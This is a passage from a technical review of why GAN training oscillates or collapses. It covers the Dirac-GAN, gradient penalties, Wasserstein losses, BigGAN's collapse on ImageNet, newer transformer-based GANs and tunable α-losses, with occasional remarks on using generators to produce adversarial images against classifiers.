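Researchers still use the Dirac-GAN to test new remedies. *Self-Distilling Generative Adversarial Networks* (2026) proves local convergence with a penalty on the generator instead, which pulls θ towards a running average of its past values. *Controlled-Minimax* (2026) uses a method from control theory to make the parameters decay to zero, whereas the baseline oscillates forever. The method also removes oscillations when training StyleGAN2-ada, a full-sized image GAN.

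### From two numbers to photographs

Photographs, like a single point on a line, fill almost none of the space they lie in, and this property causes the oscillation. Changing a photograph's pixels at random produces an image that is no longer believable as a photograph. Some directions in pixel space lead from one photograph to others, but most lead to noise.

If a generator already reproduces the data perfectly, the discriminator should give every photograph the same score. But the discriminator's loss depends only on scores inside the thin region that photographs occupy, so its score can rise steeply in directions that lead out of that region without changing the loss. That slope acts on the generator just as ψ acts on θ.

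Vaishnavh Nagarajan and Zico Kolter had earlier proved that GAN training converges near the solution when the data has a density over the whole space, meaning it is spread out in every direction. The Dirac-GAN shows that the proof needs a condition like this. It doesn't much matter whether the region that photographs occupy has exactly zero thickness, because according to Mescheder and colleagues a very thin region also leaves the eigenvalues close to the imaginary axis. Training can then converge in principle but may need impractically small steps.

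For networks of any size, they propose two versions of the zero-centred penalty:

R₁ = (γ/2) E[ ‖∇D(x)‖² ] over real images

R₂ = (γ/2) E[ ‖∇D(x)‖² ] over generated images

where ∇D(x) is the slope of the discriminator's score with respect to the pixels. With either one, they prove, both simultaneous and alternating updates converge if training starts close enough to a solution and takes small enough steps. The proof allows the data to occupy a thin region. It also assumes that some setting of the generator reproduces the data exactly and that the discriminator can detect any departure from it.

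The theorem proves only local convergence, meaning that training converges if it starts close enough to a solution. It doesn't specify how close, and a generator with random initial weights starts far from any solution. The proof also assumes that the generator can reproduce the data distribution exactly, which no real generator does for a collection of photographs, and it uses averages over the whole distribution rather than over the finite sample used in training.

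In experiments on four two-dimensional toy problems with six architectures, the penalties did only slightly better than no penalty. They helped much more on ImageNet and on 1024 × 1024 pictures of faces, where training soon led to mode collapse without a penalty but stayed stable with R₁. Some GANs may have stable solutions even without a penalty. Mescheder and colleagues describe two forms these could take, but don't know when such solutions exist for data as complex as photographs.

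### Vanishing gradients

A generator can also fail because it receives almost no gradient. *Generative Adversarial Networks (GANs)*, a survey of the theory by Padala and Gujar (2018), lists this among the causes of non-convergence. Unlike an oscillating generator, one that receives almost no gradient barely changes.

The Dirac-GAN can show this too. The generator's gradient is ψ f′(θψ). At θ = 1, it is 0.27 when ψ = 1 but 0.00045 when ψ = 10. The steeper discriminator classifies the generator's sample as fake with more confidence, but the gradient it gives the generator is about 600 times smaller.

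Training is even harder when the real and generated images occupy separate or low-dimensional regions. Martin Arjovsky and Léon Bottou showed in *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks* (2017) that the best discriminator then tells them apart perfectly and has zero gradient almost everywhere. Whoever trains the GAN therefore has to keep the discriminator good enough to give the generator reliable directions, but not so good that the gradient vanishes. The alternative generator loss restores the gradient (to almost 10 in the example with ψ = 10), but Arjovsky and Bottou found that it makes the updates unstable.

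### The Wasserstein GAN

*Wasserstein GAN* (Arjovsky, Chintala and Bottou, 2017) traces the problem to how a standard GAN measures the difference between real and generated data. In its example, real data are spread evenly along a vertical line segment, and generated data along a parallel segment a distance |θ| away. The Jensen–Shannon divergence between them is log 2 for every θ except 0, where it drops to zero, so while the segments are apart the generator has no gradient to follow. The Wasserstein distance is the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. In this example it equals |θ|, so it shrinks steadily as the segments approach each other.

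Computing that distance directly is impractical, but it also equals

max over D of E_x[ D(x) ] − E_z[ D(G(z)) ]

provided that D never has a slope steeper than 1. A Wasserstein GAN, or WGAN, trains its discriminator, called a critic, to find this maximum, and the generator to reduce it. The critic's output is an unlimited score, so it can't saturate, and extra training gives the generator better directions instead of weaker ones. Arjovsky and colleagues used five critic updates for each generator update. They kept the slope in check by clipping every weight of the critic to between −0.01 and 0.01, which they themselves called a "clearly terrible" method.

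When researchers trained a WGAN on pictures of bedrooms, the critic's loss fell as the images improved, which gave them a measure of progress that standard GANs lacked. The WGAN also learned with two generator designs that worked badly in standard GANs. But training sometimes became unstable with Adam, a common optimiser that carries momentum from earlier steps.

In *Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs*, Gulrajani, Ahmed and colleagues (2017) blamed weight clipping for many of the remaining failures. Clipping pushed critics towards overly simple functions, and in a 12-layer critic the gradients exploded or vanished at each of the three clipping limits they tried. Their method, WGAN-GP, replaces clipping with the gradient penalty that Song and colleagues used, which keeps the critic's slope near 1.

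They then trained 200 randomly chosen architectures on ImageNet images shrunk to 32 × 32 pixels, once as a standard GAN and once as a WGAN-GP. If an Inception Score above 5 counts as success, 42 architectures succeeded both ways, 147 only as a WGAN-GP, none only as a standard GAN, and 11 neither way. With a threshold of 7, 90 failed both ways. Gulrajani and colleagues say they chose the set to show where their method works, so the test is good evidence that WGAN-GP works with many architectures, but not that it always works.

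Neither method reliably settles in the Dirac-GAN. For a WGAN the loss is ψθ, with ψ confined to the range from −1 to 1. The best critic has ψ = 1 when θ is positive and ψ = −1 when θ is negative, so ψ would have to jump as θ crosses zero. A critic that takes a fixed number of small steps can't jump, and the generator overshoots in the meantime. Close to the solution, the limit on ψ has no effect, and each simultaneous step multiplies the squared distance to the solution by 1 + h². With h = 0.1 the factor is 1.01, so the parameters spiral outward faster than they do with the standard loss.

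WGAN-GP fails for a different reason. Its penalty in this example is (γ/2)(|ψ| − 1)², which pulls the slope ψ towards 1 or −1, but the slope at the solution is 0. However close ψ gets to 0, the penalty still moves it by about hγ at each step, so training can't converge.

Mescheder and colleagues limit both results to training with a fixed number of critic updates. Training might converge if the critic were kept exactly optimal or given a suitably faster learning rate, although using different learning rates did not make training with the standard loss converge. They also acknowledge that WGAN-GP works well in practice. A generator can still produce good images without converging if it stays near the solution.

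### Mode collapse

The Dirac-GAN has only one kind of image, so mode collapse is impossible, but training still oscillates. Mode collapse needs a separate explanation, and researchers have offered several.

Arjovsky and colleagues note that when the discriminator is fixed, the generator minimizes its loss by producing only the few images that the discriminator scores as most real. This mode collapse happens because the loss is computed on each image separately and doesn't reward variety. They argue that a fully trained Wasserstein critic should prevent it, and they saw no mode collapse in their WGAN experiments.

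Thanh-Tung, Tran and Venkatesh (2019), in *Improving Generalization and Stability of Generative Adversarial Networks*, attribute GAN instability to an overfitted discriminator. If the discriminator's scores for a real image x and a generated image y always differ by at least ε, its slope somewhere between the two images must be at least ε/‖x − y‖, which grows without limit as y approaches x. The generator learns from gradients averaged over a batch of images, so one very large gradient can dominate the average and move many generated images towards the same real one.

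A generator can cover every class and still lack variety. *Pairing Regularization for Mitigating Many-to-One Collapse in GANs* (2026) distinguishes dropping whole kinds of image from collapsing within a kind, when many different latent vectors give nearly the same image. These two failures respond to different remedies.

### A relativistic loss

Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025), in *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!*, tried to fix mode collapse and oscillation together in a model called R3GAN. They attribute missing modes to the single boundary that a standard discriminator can draw between real and generated images, since the generator need only push its images just past it. Their remedy for this is an existing relativistic loss, which compares each generated image with a real one:

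L = E[ f( D(G(z)) − D(x) ) ]

Each real image then has, in effect, its own boundary. Earlier work had shown that this loss has no local minima at which the generator omits part of the data. That result concerns the shape of the loss and doesn't establish whether gradient steps reach its global minimum.

Relativistic losses don't stop the oscillation in the Dirac-GAN. Real data scores 0, so the relativistic loss is f(ψθ), which differs from the standard loss only by a constant. The gradients are therefore identical, and training circles the equilibrium along the same path. Adding R₁ or R₂ gives local convergence, as it does with the standard loss, and Huang and colleagues extend the proof to general networks under nearly the same assumptions as Mescheder and colleagues.

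Huang and colleagues tested the losses on StackedMNIST, where each image combines three handwritten digits, giving 1,000 possible combinations. With R₁ alone, both the standard and the relativistic loss diverged early in training, although both have been proven to converge locally. The discriminator's gradient exploded on generated images, and the relativistic loss still diverged at every value of γ between 0.1 and 100. They attribute this to generated images being far from the real ones at first, so that a penalty on real images does little to control the discriminator's gradient on generated ones.

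With R₁ and R₂ together, training was stable with both losses. The GAN trained with the standard loss still produced only 693 of the 1,000 combinations, while the one trained with the relativistic loss produced all of them, so stable training does not ensure that a GAN covers all of its data.

Thanh-Tung and colleagues had argued that penalising the discriminator's slope only at the real and generated images isn't enough, because the slope can still explode between them. They proposed penalising it all along the paths that connect real images to generated ones. Huang and colleagues trained successfully on StackedMNIST without this broader penalty, but they used a small network and very simple images.

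## Training collapse and compute cost on ImageNet

StackedMNIST has 1,000 combinations of digits and ImageNet has 1,000 classes. A StackedMNIST generator can reuse the same ten digits in every combination, but ImageNet classes such as goldfish, viaducts and wigs have almost nothing in common. *Setting-Matched and Semantics-Scaled Benchmarking of One-Step Generative Models* (2026) puts the ImageNet training set at 1.28 million photographs, so a generator must learn each class from about 1,280 examples.

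When Augustus Odena, Christopher Olah and Jonathon Shlens introduced the AC-GAN in *Conditional Image Synthesis with Auxiliary Classifier GANs* (2017), they trained 100 separate AC-GANs on ten ImageNet classes each, rather than one network on all 1,000. Splitting the classes this way would weaken the label check in Song and colleagues' attack, which relies on the auxiliary classifier to confirm that an image still shows the intended class. A classifier limited to ten classes cannot show that an image has drifted into one of the other 990.

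### BigGAN and larger batches

By 2018 a single GAN could generate images from all 1,000 ImageNet classes, but not well. The best one, SA-GAN, had an Inception Score of 52.5 and an FID of 18.65 at 128 × 128 pixels. *Large Scale GAN Training for High Fidelity Natural Image Synthesis* (Brock, Donahue and Simonyan, 2018) improved these scores to 166.5 and 7.4 with its BigGAN models, mostly by training at a larger scale.

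Brock and colleagues kept much of SA-GAN's design. The generator and discriminator both use spectral normalisation, which divides each weight matrix by its largest singular value, the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch an input. This limits how steeply a layer's output can change. The team then made each layer 50 percent wider and the batch, the set of images used for each update, eight times as large. Two smaller changes sped up training. The generator's layers share one learned vector per class, and parts of the latent vector feed directly into several layers instead of only the first. The team also added a mild penalty called orthogonal regularisation, which discourages the generator's filters from duplicating one another.

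| Batch size | Design | Iterations before collapse | FID | IS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | SA-GAN | no collapse by 1,000,000 | 18.65 | 52.5 |
| 512 | original width | no collapse by 1,000,000 | 15.30 | 58.8 |
| 1,024 | original width | no collapse by 1,000,000 | 14.88 | 63.0 |
| 2,048 | original width | 732,000 | 12.39 | 76.9 |
| 2,048 | 50% wider | 295,000 | 9.54 | 93.0 |
| 2,048 | 50% wider, all other changes | 165,000 | 8.51 | 99.3 |
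| 2,048 | original width, all other changes | 371,000 | 10.48 | 86.9 |

The scores for runs that collapsed come from copies of the network saved just beforehand. The last three rows are averages over eight runs.

Brock and colleagues conjecture that larger batches help because each one covers more of the data. This is plausible because most classes are missing from a small batch and so have no influence on that update. If the classes are equally common, a random batch of 256 photographs contains about 226 of the 1,000 classes on average, and a batch of 2,048 contains about 871.

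Runs with different batch sizes are better compared by images processed than by iterations, because each iteration uses more images when the batch is larger. The iteration counts in the table therefore make larger batches look more prone to collapse than the image counts do. Counting one batch per iteration, SA-GAN processed 256 million images in its million iterations, while the full BigGAN design collapsed after 338 million. At the original width, the run with a batch of 2,048 processed 1.5 billion images before it collapsed, more than the 1 billion that the run with a batch of 1,024 processed in total. The evidence against wider networks is stronger. With the batch fixed at 2,048, runs with the extra width collapsed in less than half as many iterations, with or without the other changes.

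BigGAN's headline scores also depend on how the generator is sampled. The "truncation trick" redraws any entry of the latent vector that lies beyond a chosen threshold, which improves individual images but makes them less varied as a set. BigGAN-deep, a version with four times as many layers, had an IS of 124.5 and an FID of 5.7 without truncation. Its IS of 166.5 was measured at the threshold where it matches the IS of ImageNet's validation photographs. Barratt and Sharma's figure of about 64 for such photographs came from a different set-up. Stronger truncation raised the IS to 253, above the training photographs' 233, but worsened the FID to 25. Many networks produced images with obvious artefacts when given truncated vectors. Only 16 percent of the trained models worked with truncation before Brock and colleagues added orthogonal regularisation, and 60 percent did afterwards.

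### Looking for the cause

When BigGAN collapses, image quality drops from its best to its worst within a few hundred iterations. Brock and colleagues tracked many statistics during training to find a warning sign. The most informative were the three largest singular values of each weight matrix, measured before normalisation. These values stayed moderate in most of the generator's layers, but in a few, typically including the first, they grew throughout training and exploded at the collapse.

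To find out whether the explosion was a cause or a symptom, the team prevented it. One method penalised the largest singular value σ₀ for departing from a target. Another subtracted the excess directly:

W_new = W − max(0, σ₀ − σ_clamp) v₀u₀ᵀ

where u₀ and v₀ are the directions that belong to σ₀, and σ_clamp is the largest value allowed. Both methods kept the singular values under control, and training collapsed anyway. Exploding weights in the generator are therefore not necessary for a collapse.

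The discriminator's singular values, unlike the generator's, were noisy, with sudden spikes that slowly died away, and they jumped at the collapse without exploding. Its loss fell towards zero during training and then rose sharply. Brock and colleagues suspected that the discriminator was memorising the training photographs, so they tested discriminators that had not yet collapsed on the training and validation sets. The discriminators classified more than 98 percent of the training photographs as real, but only 50 to 55 percent of the validation photographs, which is about as accurate as guessing.

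Memorisation could produce the spikes because BigGAN uses a hinge loss, which gives no gradient for an image that the discriminator already classifies correctly by a sufficient margin. Once the discriminator had memorised the real photographs, only the generated images would contribute to its updates, and they would push its scores towards "generated". Eventually this bias would make the discriminator misclassify many real photographs at once, and a large correction would follow.

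The explanation fits the spikes, but the remedies it suggests did not work well. A Wasserstein loss, which never goes flat, kept training stable for no more than a few thousand iterations. Widening the hinge loss's margin by up to a factor of three neither prevented collapse nor reduced the noise. A smaller discriminator, which has less capacity to memorise, gave worse images. The discriminators memorised the data under every penalty, including some that prevented collapse, so memorisation alone does not seem to be enough to cause collapse.

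### Freezing one network

Brock and colleagues also resumed training with different settings from copies of the model saved 10,000 or 20,000 iterations before a collapse. Doubling both learning rates, which control the size of each update, caused an immediate collapse, even though the doubled rates were usually safe at the start of training. Lowering only the discriminator's rate also caused an immediate collapse. Lowering only the generator's rate could delay collapse by more than 100,000 iterations, but the images stopped improving.

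The most drastic version of this experiment froze one network. With the generator frozen, the discriminator stayed stable and its loss slowly approached zero. Freezing the discriminator instead made the generator collapse at once, which drove the discriminator's loss above 300, compared with a normal range of 0 to 3.

From this, Brock and colleagues conclude that the discriminator has to keep up with the generator, but that giving it an advantage does not guarantee stability. The second half of the experiment is not very surprising, because a generator that trains against a frozen discriminator is in much the same position as Song and colleagues' search, which looks for the mistakes of a fixed classifier and usually finds them. The result shows that BigGAN's discriminator makes such mistakes and that only continued training keeps the generator from exploiting them. It does not explain why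 the discriminator falls behind in an ordinary run.

### Spectral collapse

*Spectral Regularization for Combating Mode Collapse in GANs* (Liu, Tang et al., 2019) examined all the discriminator's singular values instead of the largest three. Liu and colleagues trained GANs with spectral normalisation in 26 settings that differed in dataset, batch size and discriminator width. In the ten settings where training failed, normalisation held the largest singular value at 1 but most of the others fell close to zero, which Liu and colleagues call spectral collapse. Each layer of the discriminator then responds to only a few directions in its input. In the other 16 settings, the distribution of singular values kept its shape.

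Liu and colleagues' remedy, spectral regularisation, raises the smaller singular values before the normalisation. The ImageNet version records the highest ratio each singular value has had to the largest one, and restores that ratio whenever it drops. With spectral regularisation, training failed in none of the 26 settings. On ImageNet, with a batch of 2,048, the ordinary GAN began to fail at around 40,000 iterations. When Liu and colleagues resumed from that point with their method, training continued normally, and the best IS rose from 21.8 to 31.6. Because the method acts directly on the singular values, these results are better evidence that their decline causes the failure than the correlation alone.

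Spectral collapse may cause a different failure from the one seen in BigGAN, though. At the same batch size and width, BigGAN's first test lasted 732,000 iterations and reached an IS of 76.9, so Liu and colleagues' networks failed much earlier and at a much lower quality. The two largest singular values in BigGAN's discriminator stayed about equal, whereas in spectral collapse nearly all the others fall far below the largest. Width also had opposite effects in the two studies. On CIFAR-10, Liu and colleagues' narrowest discriminators failed at every batch size and their widest at none, but they varied only the discriminator, while Brock and colleagues widened both networks. Both sets of results would fit the explanation that training fails when the discriminator is too narrow to keep up with its generator, but neither team tested spectral regularisation on the full BigGAN design.

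### What stability and scale cost

Brock and colleagues could prevent collapse only by making the images worse. They tried the zero-centred gradient penalty R₁, which makes a GAN converge near its solution by flattening the discriminator there. At the recommended strength of 10, training no longer collapsed, but the IS fell by 45 percent to about 55, hardly better than SA-GAN. At a strength of 1, the weakest setting that still prevented sudden collapse, the IS fell by 20 percent. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the discriminator during training, also prevented collapse in one run, with a maximum IS of 70.

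They chose to let the network collapse and use a copy saved beforehand. This works because a GAN attack needs only a good generator, even if that generator would have collapsed later in training. However, someone has to watch the run, save copies often and accept that further training will not improve the result.

Training ran on TPU v3 chips, Google's processors for neural networks, and took between 24 and 48 hours for most models. The number of processor cores grew with the size of the images:

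| Image size | Cores | Core-hours for one run |
|---|---|---|
| 128 × 128 | 128 | 3,072 to 6,144 |
| 256 × 256 | 256 | 6,144 to 12,288 |
| 512 × 512 | 512 | 12,288 to 24,576 |

These figures are for a single successful run, and developing the model took many more. Brock and colleagues trained five of their designs eight times each. If each run lasted the usual time, this took between 123,000 and 246,000 core-hours at the smallest image size. They had already tried all 49 pairings of seven learning rates for each network at smaller batch sizes. An attacker who wanted to change BigGAN's training from the start would face similar computing demands. Most attackers would be better off using the trained generators that Brock and colleagues published.

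### The same design on a larger dataset

Brock and colleagues also trained BigGAN on JFT-300M, a Google collection from which they used 292 million images with 8,500 labels. That is about 230 times as many images as ImageNet and more than eight times as many classes, and many of the pictures contain several objects. The same design remained stable for many hundreds of thousands of iterations, which suggests that the variety of ImageNet did not cause the collapse. It also benefited from wider layers that had brought no improvement on ImageNet.

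Complexity alone therefore can't explain the collapse, and repetition is a better candidate. The full design had gone through ImageNet's 1.28 million photographs about 264 times by the time it collapsed. With the same batch size, half a million iterations on JFT-300M amount to only three and a half passes through the data, which gives the discriminator far less opportunity to memorise individual images.

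The best JFT-300M generator had an IS of 30.6, compared with 50.9 for real images from that dataset, so it was still far from matching its data. (These scores use a classifier trained on JFT-300M and do not measure quality relative to ImageNet.) A discriminator with an easier task may be less prone to failure for reasons unrelated to memorisation, which weakens the comparison. Training on a random ImageNet-sized subset of JFT-300M would help to separate the two explanations, but Brock and colleagues do not report such a test.

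### Class leakage

Brock and colleagues noticed that partly trained BigGANs produced some images of one class with features of another, which they call class leakage. It differs from mode collapse, since the images can be varied, and from the shapeless textures that earlier GANs often produced. Some classes were also much harder to generate than others. The generator did well on dogs, which are common in ImageNet and recognisable by their texture, and badly on crowds, where the arrangement of the parts matters more.

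Leakage is worse than ordinary poor quality for an attacker who relies on intended labels. Suppose the generator is given the label "church" and produces an image with the long row of arches of a viaduct. If the classifier labels it "viaduct", an automatic count will include it as a successful attack, although the label has partly flipped and people might disagree about what the image shows. A search for images that lower the classifier's confidence in "church" also tends to find images like this, because mixing in another class easily lowers that confidence.

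Brock and colleagues don't report how often class leakage occurs. They describe it only in partly trained models, so it may be rare in finished ones. But fine-tuning a finished BigGAN to fool a classifier changes its weights again, so an attacker can't assume that the classes will stay separate.

Some of their models had another label-related fault, where the generator produced only one or two different images for certain classes but varied images for the rest. The final models did not appear to have this fault. When a model has it, a thousand generated images of an affected class may contain only one or two distinct attacks.

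### R3GAN at 32 and 64 pixels

By 2025, a simple GAN could score better than a strong diffusion model on small ImageNet images. R3GAN, which Huang and colleagues built around a relativistic loss and two gradient penalties, reached an FID of 1.27 on ImageNet at 32 × 32 pixels and 2.09 at 64 × 64 (lower is better). At 64 × 64, BigGAN-deep had scored 4.06 and EDM, a diffusion model, had scored 2.23. EDM makes an image by removing noise step by step, which took 79 runs of its network per image, while a GAN runs its generator once.

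Another GAN, StyleGAN-XL, has lower FIDs of 1.10 and 1.52. But its discriminator contains a classifier trained on ImageNet, and the Inception network used to compute the FID was trained on ImageNet too. Huang and colleagues cite earlier findings that such a discriminator can improve the FID without making images look better to people. R3GAN uses no pretrained network, so its scores are easier to interpret. It also covers the data better than BigGAN-deep, with a recall of 0.59 at 64 pixels compared with 0.48, though many diffusion models reach about 0.63.

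R₁ and R₂ do not always keep training stable. On ImageNet, a common setting of the Adam optimiser made R3GAN's training unstable. A 16-bit number format used by other GANs severely impaired training, but a different 16-bit format worked. Adding capacity to the layers that handle coarse structure mainly made the networks overfit sooner. Huang and colleagues had not tried ImageNet at higher resolutions.

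The paper gives two conflicting figures for the ImageNet training time. The first is one day on 32 Nvidia H100 processors, or 768 processor-hours. The second is about 5,000 hours, which would mean six and a half days on 32 processors. Each ImageNet model trained on a billion images, or about 780 passes over the dataset.

### An "ImageNet" of twenty classes

Some papers use the name ImageNet for a small part of it. *IGAN* (Hashim, Al-Shuwaili and colleagues, 2026) reports an FID of 15.08 and an IS of 68.25 on "ImageNet" at 64 × 64 pixels, and claims a large improvement over BigGAN. Its dataset has 20 classes and 10,336 images, less than one percent of the full training set. The scores for BigGAN and the other models compared come from earlier papers, so they do not show how those models would perform on the same images.

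The IS is also hard to explain. If Inception classified every generated image with certainty as one of the 20 classes, the score could not exceed 20. A score of 68.25 means that either Inception's predictions were spread over many classes the generator never learned, or the calculation differed from the usual one. In both cases, the score is little evidence of whether a GAN can be trained stably on 1,000 classes.

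### Adversarial generators at 256 pixels

BigGAN and R3GAN generate pixels directly. Most newer models work on compressed images, which a separately trained network called a variational autoencoder (VAE) turns back into pixels. The usual VAE reduces a 256 × 256 colour image from 196,608 numbers to 4,096, so the generator and the discriminator process 48 times fewer values.

In *Scalable GANs with Transformers*, Hyun, Lee and Heo (2025) combined such a VAE with transformers, the architecture behind most large language models. Their model, GAT, reaches an FID of 2.18 at 256 pixels after 60 passes over ImageNet. It uses a relativistic loss and approximates R₁ and R₂ by comparing the discriminator's score for an image with its score for the same image plus a little noise. This avoids the compute-intensive second round of differentiation that an exact gradient penalty requires.

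Hyun and colleagues found that larger versions diverged if they kept the learning rate of a smaller one. With the same rate, a wider network's output changes more at each update. They therefore reduced the rate in proportion to the width:

η_new = η_base · C_base / C_new

where η is the learning rate and C the number of channels in each layer. With this rule, all four sizes of GAT trained without separate tuning, and the larger ones gave better images. When they trained their second-smallest model with the smallest one's rate, it diverged.

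They also fitted a power law in which FID is proportional to total computation to the power −0.456, so halving the FID takes about 4.6 times as much computation. Enlarging the discriminator helped more than enlarging the generator, which fits Brock and colleagues' finding that training depends on the discriminator keeping up with the generator.

GAT relies on a second pretrained network, DINOv2, which is a large general-purpose vision model. During training, the discriminator learns to match the features that DINOv2 computes for real photographs. This improved the FID considerably. To check that the gain was not specific to Inception's features, Hyun and colleagues recomputed the distance with features from CLIP, a model trained on images and captions. GAT scored 1.86 and StyleGAN-XL 2.62, a wider gap than between their ordinary FIDs of 2.18 and 2.30.

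*Adversarial Flow Models* (Lin, Yang et al., 2025) proposes another explanation for the instability. The GAN loss requires the generated images as a whole to match the data, but it does not specify which latent vector should produce which image. There are infinitely many ways to pair them, and the generator can keep drifting from one to another during training. This drift can't be the only cause, because the Dirac-GAN oscillates even though its generator ignores the latent vector, but it could add to the instability in a large network.

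Lin and colleagues remove the freedom by giving z as many entries as the compressed image has, n, and adding a transport loss to the generator's usual one:

L_ot = E_z[ (1/n) ‖G(z) − z‖² ]

This loss penalizes the generator for moving each latent vector farther than necessary. Among all the pairings that reproduce the data, one has the lowest total penalty, so the generator has a fixed target. The weight on this loss has to shrink during training, because the generator would minimize the loss by returning the noise unchanged. After 100 passes, a small model had an FID of 29.4 with a constant weight and 8.5 with a shrinking one.

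Without the transport loss, their transformers diverged at all three gradient penalty strengths they tried, with FIDs above 170 after 20 passes. With the loss, the best setting had an FID of 54 after the same number of passes. GAT trains transformers without a transport loss, but it uses DINOv2's features and extra training signals for the generator's intermediate layers.

Lin and colleagues' standard 28-layer model has an FID of 2.38 after 125 passes. Running the signal through its layers four times, for an effective depth of 112, lowers the FID to 1.94 but takes correspondingly more compute per image. They use no pretrained feature network, but much of the quality comes from a classifier they trained on ImageNet and used to reward the generator for recognisable images. Without this reward, the 28-layer model's FID was 3.86. The reward should help an attacker by discouraging class leakage,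 but it may also steer the generator away from images that are difficult for classifiers.

| Generator | FID at 256 pixels | Other networks used in training |
|---|---|---|
| BigGAN | 6.95 | none |
| StyleGAN-XL | 2.30 | ImageNet classifier |
| GAT | 2.18 | VAE, DINOv2 |
| Adversarial flow model, 28 layers | 2.38 | VAE, ImageNet classifier |
| Adversarial flow model, 112 layers | 1.94 | VAE, ImageNet classifier |

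The number of passes only roughly indicates the computation required, since these generators have hundreds of millions of weights and each pass takes more computation than one of BigGAN's. Lin and colleagues estimate that their 28-layer model needs 1.88 times the training computation of AlphaFlow, a one-step generator without a discriminator that has an FID of 2.81. Most of the extra computation is for the discriminator's losses and penalties.

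Other one-step and few-step methods have since improved on these scores. *One-Step Generative Modeling via Wasserstein Gradient Flows* (2026) reports an FID of 1.29 with a single step, and 1.52 for a version with only 133 million weights. *An End-to-End Latent-Rollout Approach for Pushing Few-Step ImageNet-256 Generation to FID 1.11* (2026) reports an FID of 1.11 with a few steps.

Researchers have found a smaller role for the discriminator, as a way to improve a generator already trained by another method. *Continuous Adversarial Flow Models* (2026) uses an adversarial loss to refine models trained by flow matching, a close relative of diffusion, and obtains better ImageNet images. *AdvFD* (2026) further trains one-step generators with a loss that directly reduces Fréchet distances, the kind of quantity that the FID measures, and adds an adversarial term. A generator trained to reduce these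 distances can score well without its images looking better, so *AdvFD* also reports distances computed with features from other vision networks, including some not used in training.

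## Changing the loss functions to stabilise GAN training

Gradient penalties add a term to the GAN's existing loss. Another approach is to change the loss itself. In *Addressing GAN Training Instabilities via Tunable Classification Losses*, Welfert, Kurri and colleagues (2023) give the generator and the discriminator different loss functions and call the result a dual-objective GAN. This GAN has no target classifier, unlike the attack of the same name by Dunn and colleagues. The two are easy to confuse, especially because Welfert, Otstot and colleagues (2023) presented a version of the work, *Tunable Dual-Objective GANs for Stable Training*, at a workshop on adversarial machine learning.

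### The α-loss

A discriminator is a classifier with two classes, so it can train on any loss that suits classifiers. The standard GAN uses the log-loss, −log p, where p is the probability that the discriminator gives to the right answer. Welfert and colleagues replace it with the α-loss:

ℓ_α(p) = α/(α − 1) · ( 1 − p^((α−1)/α) )

If p is the probability the discriminator gives to the right answer, the loss is 1/p − 1 at α = 1/2, approaches −log p as α approaches 1, and approaches 1 − p as α goes to infinity. When p is 0.01, these losses are 99, 4.6 and 0.99. A small α therefore penalises confident mistakes heavily, which makes the discriminator's predictions less confident.

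The GAN formula then becomes

V_α(D, G) = E_x[ −ℓ_α(D(x)) ] + E_z[ −ℓ_α(1 − D(G(z))) ]

which is the original 2014 formula when α = 1. The discriminator's updates raise V_α with α set to α_D, and the generator's updates lower it with α set to α_G. If the two values are equal, the game is zero-sum. If they differ, the networks are scoring the same images by different formulas, so their gains and losses no longer cancel. Welfert and colleagues call this an (α_D, α_G)-GAN.

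They also offer a version of the alternative generator loss that Goodfellow and colleagues recommended in 2014. In this version, the generator minimises E_z[ ℓ_αG(D(G(z))) ]. Otstot (2023), in *Towards Addressing GAN Training Instabilities*, counts the 2014 recommendation as the first dual-objective GAN.

Each network needs its own complete formula. In *Generalized Dual Discriminator GANs*, Chandana, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) considered a single formula with one α for real images and another for generated ones, but the best discriminator would then not return one half even when the generator is perfect.

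### When the generator still matches the data

For a fixed generator, the discriminator that maximises V_αD is

D*(x) = p_data(x)^α_D / ( p_data(x)^α_D + p_g(x)^α_D )

Setting α_D below 1 pulls every output towards one half. (A different loss, in *α-GAN by Rényi Cross Entropy* (2025), has a best discriminator of the same form, but both networks share one α and the game stays zero-sum.)

With this discriminator in place, Welfert and colleagues prove that the generator's loss equals a constant plus

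∫ p_g(x) · f( p_data(x)/p_g(x) ) dx

This is an f-divergence, a family of measures of the difference between two distributions that includes the Jensen–Shannon divergence. The function f depends on α_D and α_G, is convex and equals zero at 1. The divergence is smallest only when the generator reproduces the data exactly, provided that one of two conditions holds:

- α_D ≤ 1 and α_G > α_D/(α_D + 1)
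- α_D > 1 and α_D/2 < α_G ≤ α_D

With the alternative generator loss, the condition is α_D + α_G > α_D·α_G. All the conditions make f strictly convex, and they allow a wide range of parameter values. For example, when α_D = 0.5, the first condition allows any α_G above 1/3.

Like the 2014 theorem, this one assumes ideal conditions and does not show that gradient steps lead to the minimum. The Dirac-GAN, the two-parameter example of Mescheder and colleagues, shows the difference. Near its solution, the α-losses replace the slope of 1/2 by 2^(1/α_D − 2) in the discriminator's update and by 2^(1/α_G − 2) in the generator's. The eigenvalues become

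± i · √( 2^(1/α_D − 2) · 2^(1/α_G − 2) )

which have no real part for any choice of α_D and α_G, so training still circles. Close to the solution, choosing two values of α amounts to choosing two learning rates, and that did not make the Dirac-GAN converge either. At α_D = 0.3 and α_G = 1 the rotation is more than twice as fast as in the standard GAN. Whatever the α-loss does for stability, it must do it farther from the solution.

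Welfert and colleagues also prove an upper bound on the error from training on a finite sample. With enough generated images, the bound shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of real images. The bound does not contain α_D, which they attribute to their method of proof, so it does not help in choosing α_D, the parameter that mattered most in their experiments.

### The gradient for a poor image

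The α-loss is meant to help when the discriminator rejects an image with near-certainty. Welfert and colleagues show that changing α_D and α_G never alters the direction in which the loss pushes a generated image, assuming the discriminator is at its optimum. It only multiplies the push by a factor. For the original generator loss the factor is

C = α_D · D* · (1 − D*)^(1 − 1/α_G)

and for the alternative loss it is

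C_alt = α_D · (1 − D*) · D*^(1 − 1/α_G)

If an image is 99 times as likely to come from the generator as from the data, a standard discriminator outputs 0.01. With α_D = 0.5, the ratio of 99 is replaced by its square root, about 9.95, and the output rises to 1/10.95, or 0.091.

| α_D | α_G | Discriminator's output | Factor, original loss | Factor, alternative loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.99 |
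| 0.5 | 1 | 0.091 | 0.046 | 0.45 |
| 0.5 | 1.2 | 0.091 | 0.045 | 0.30 |

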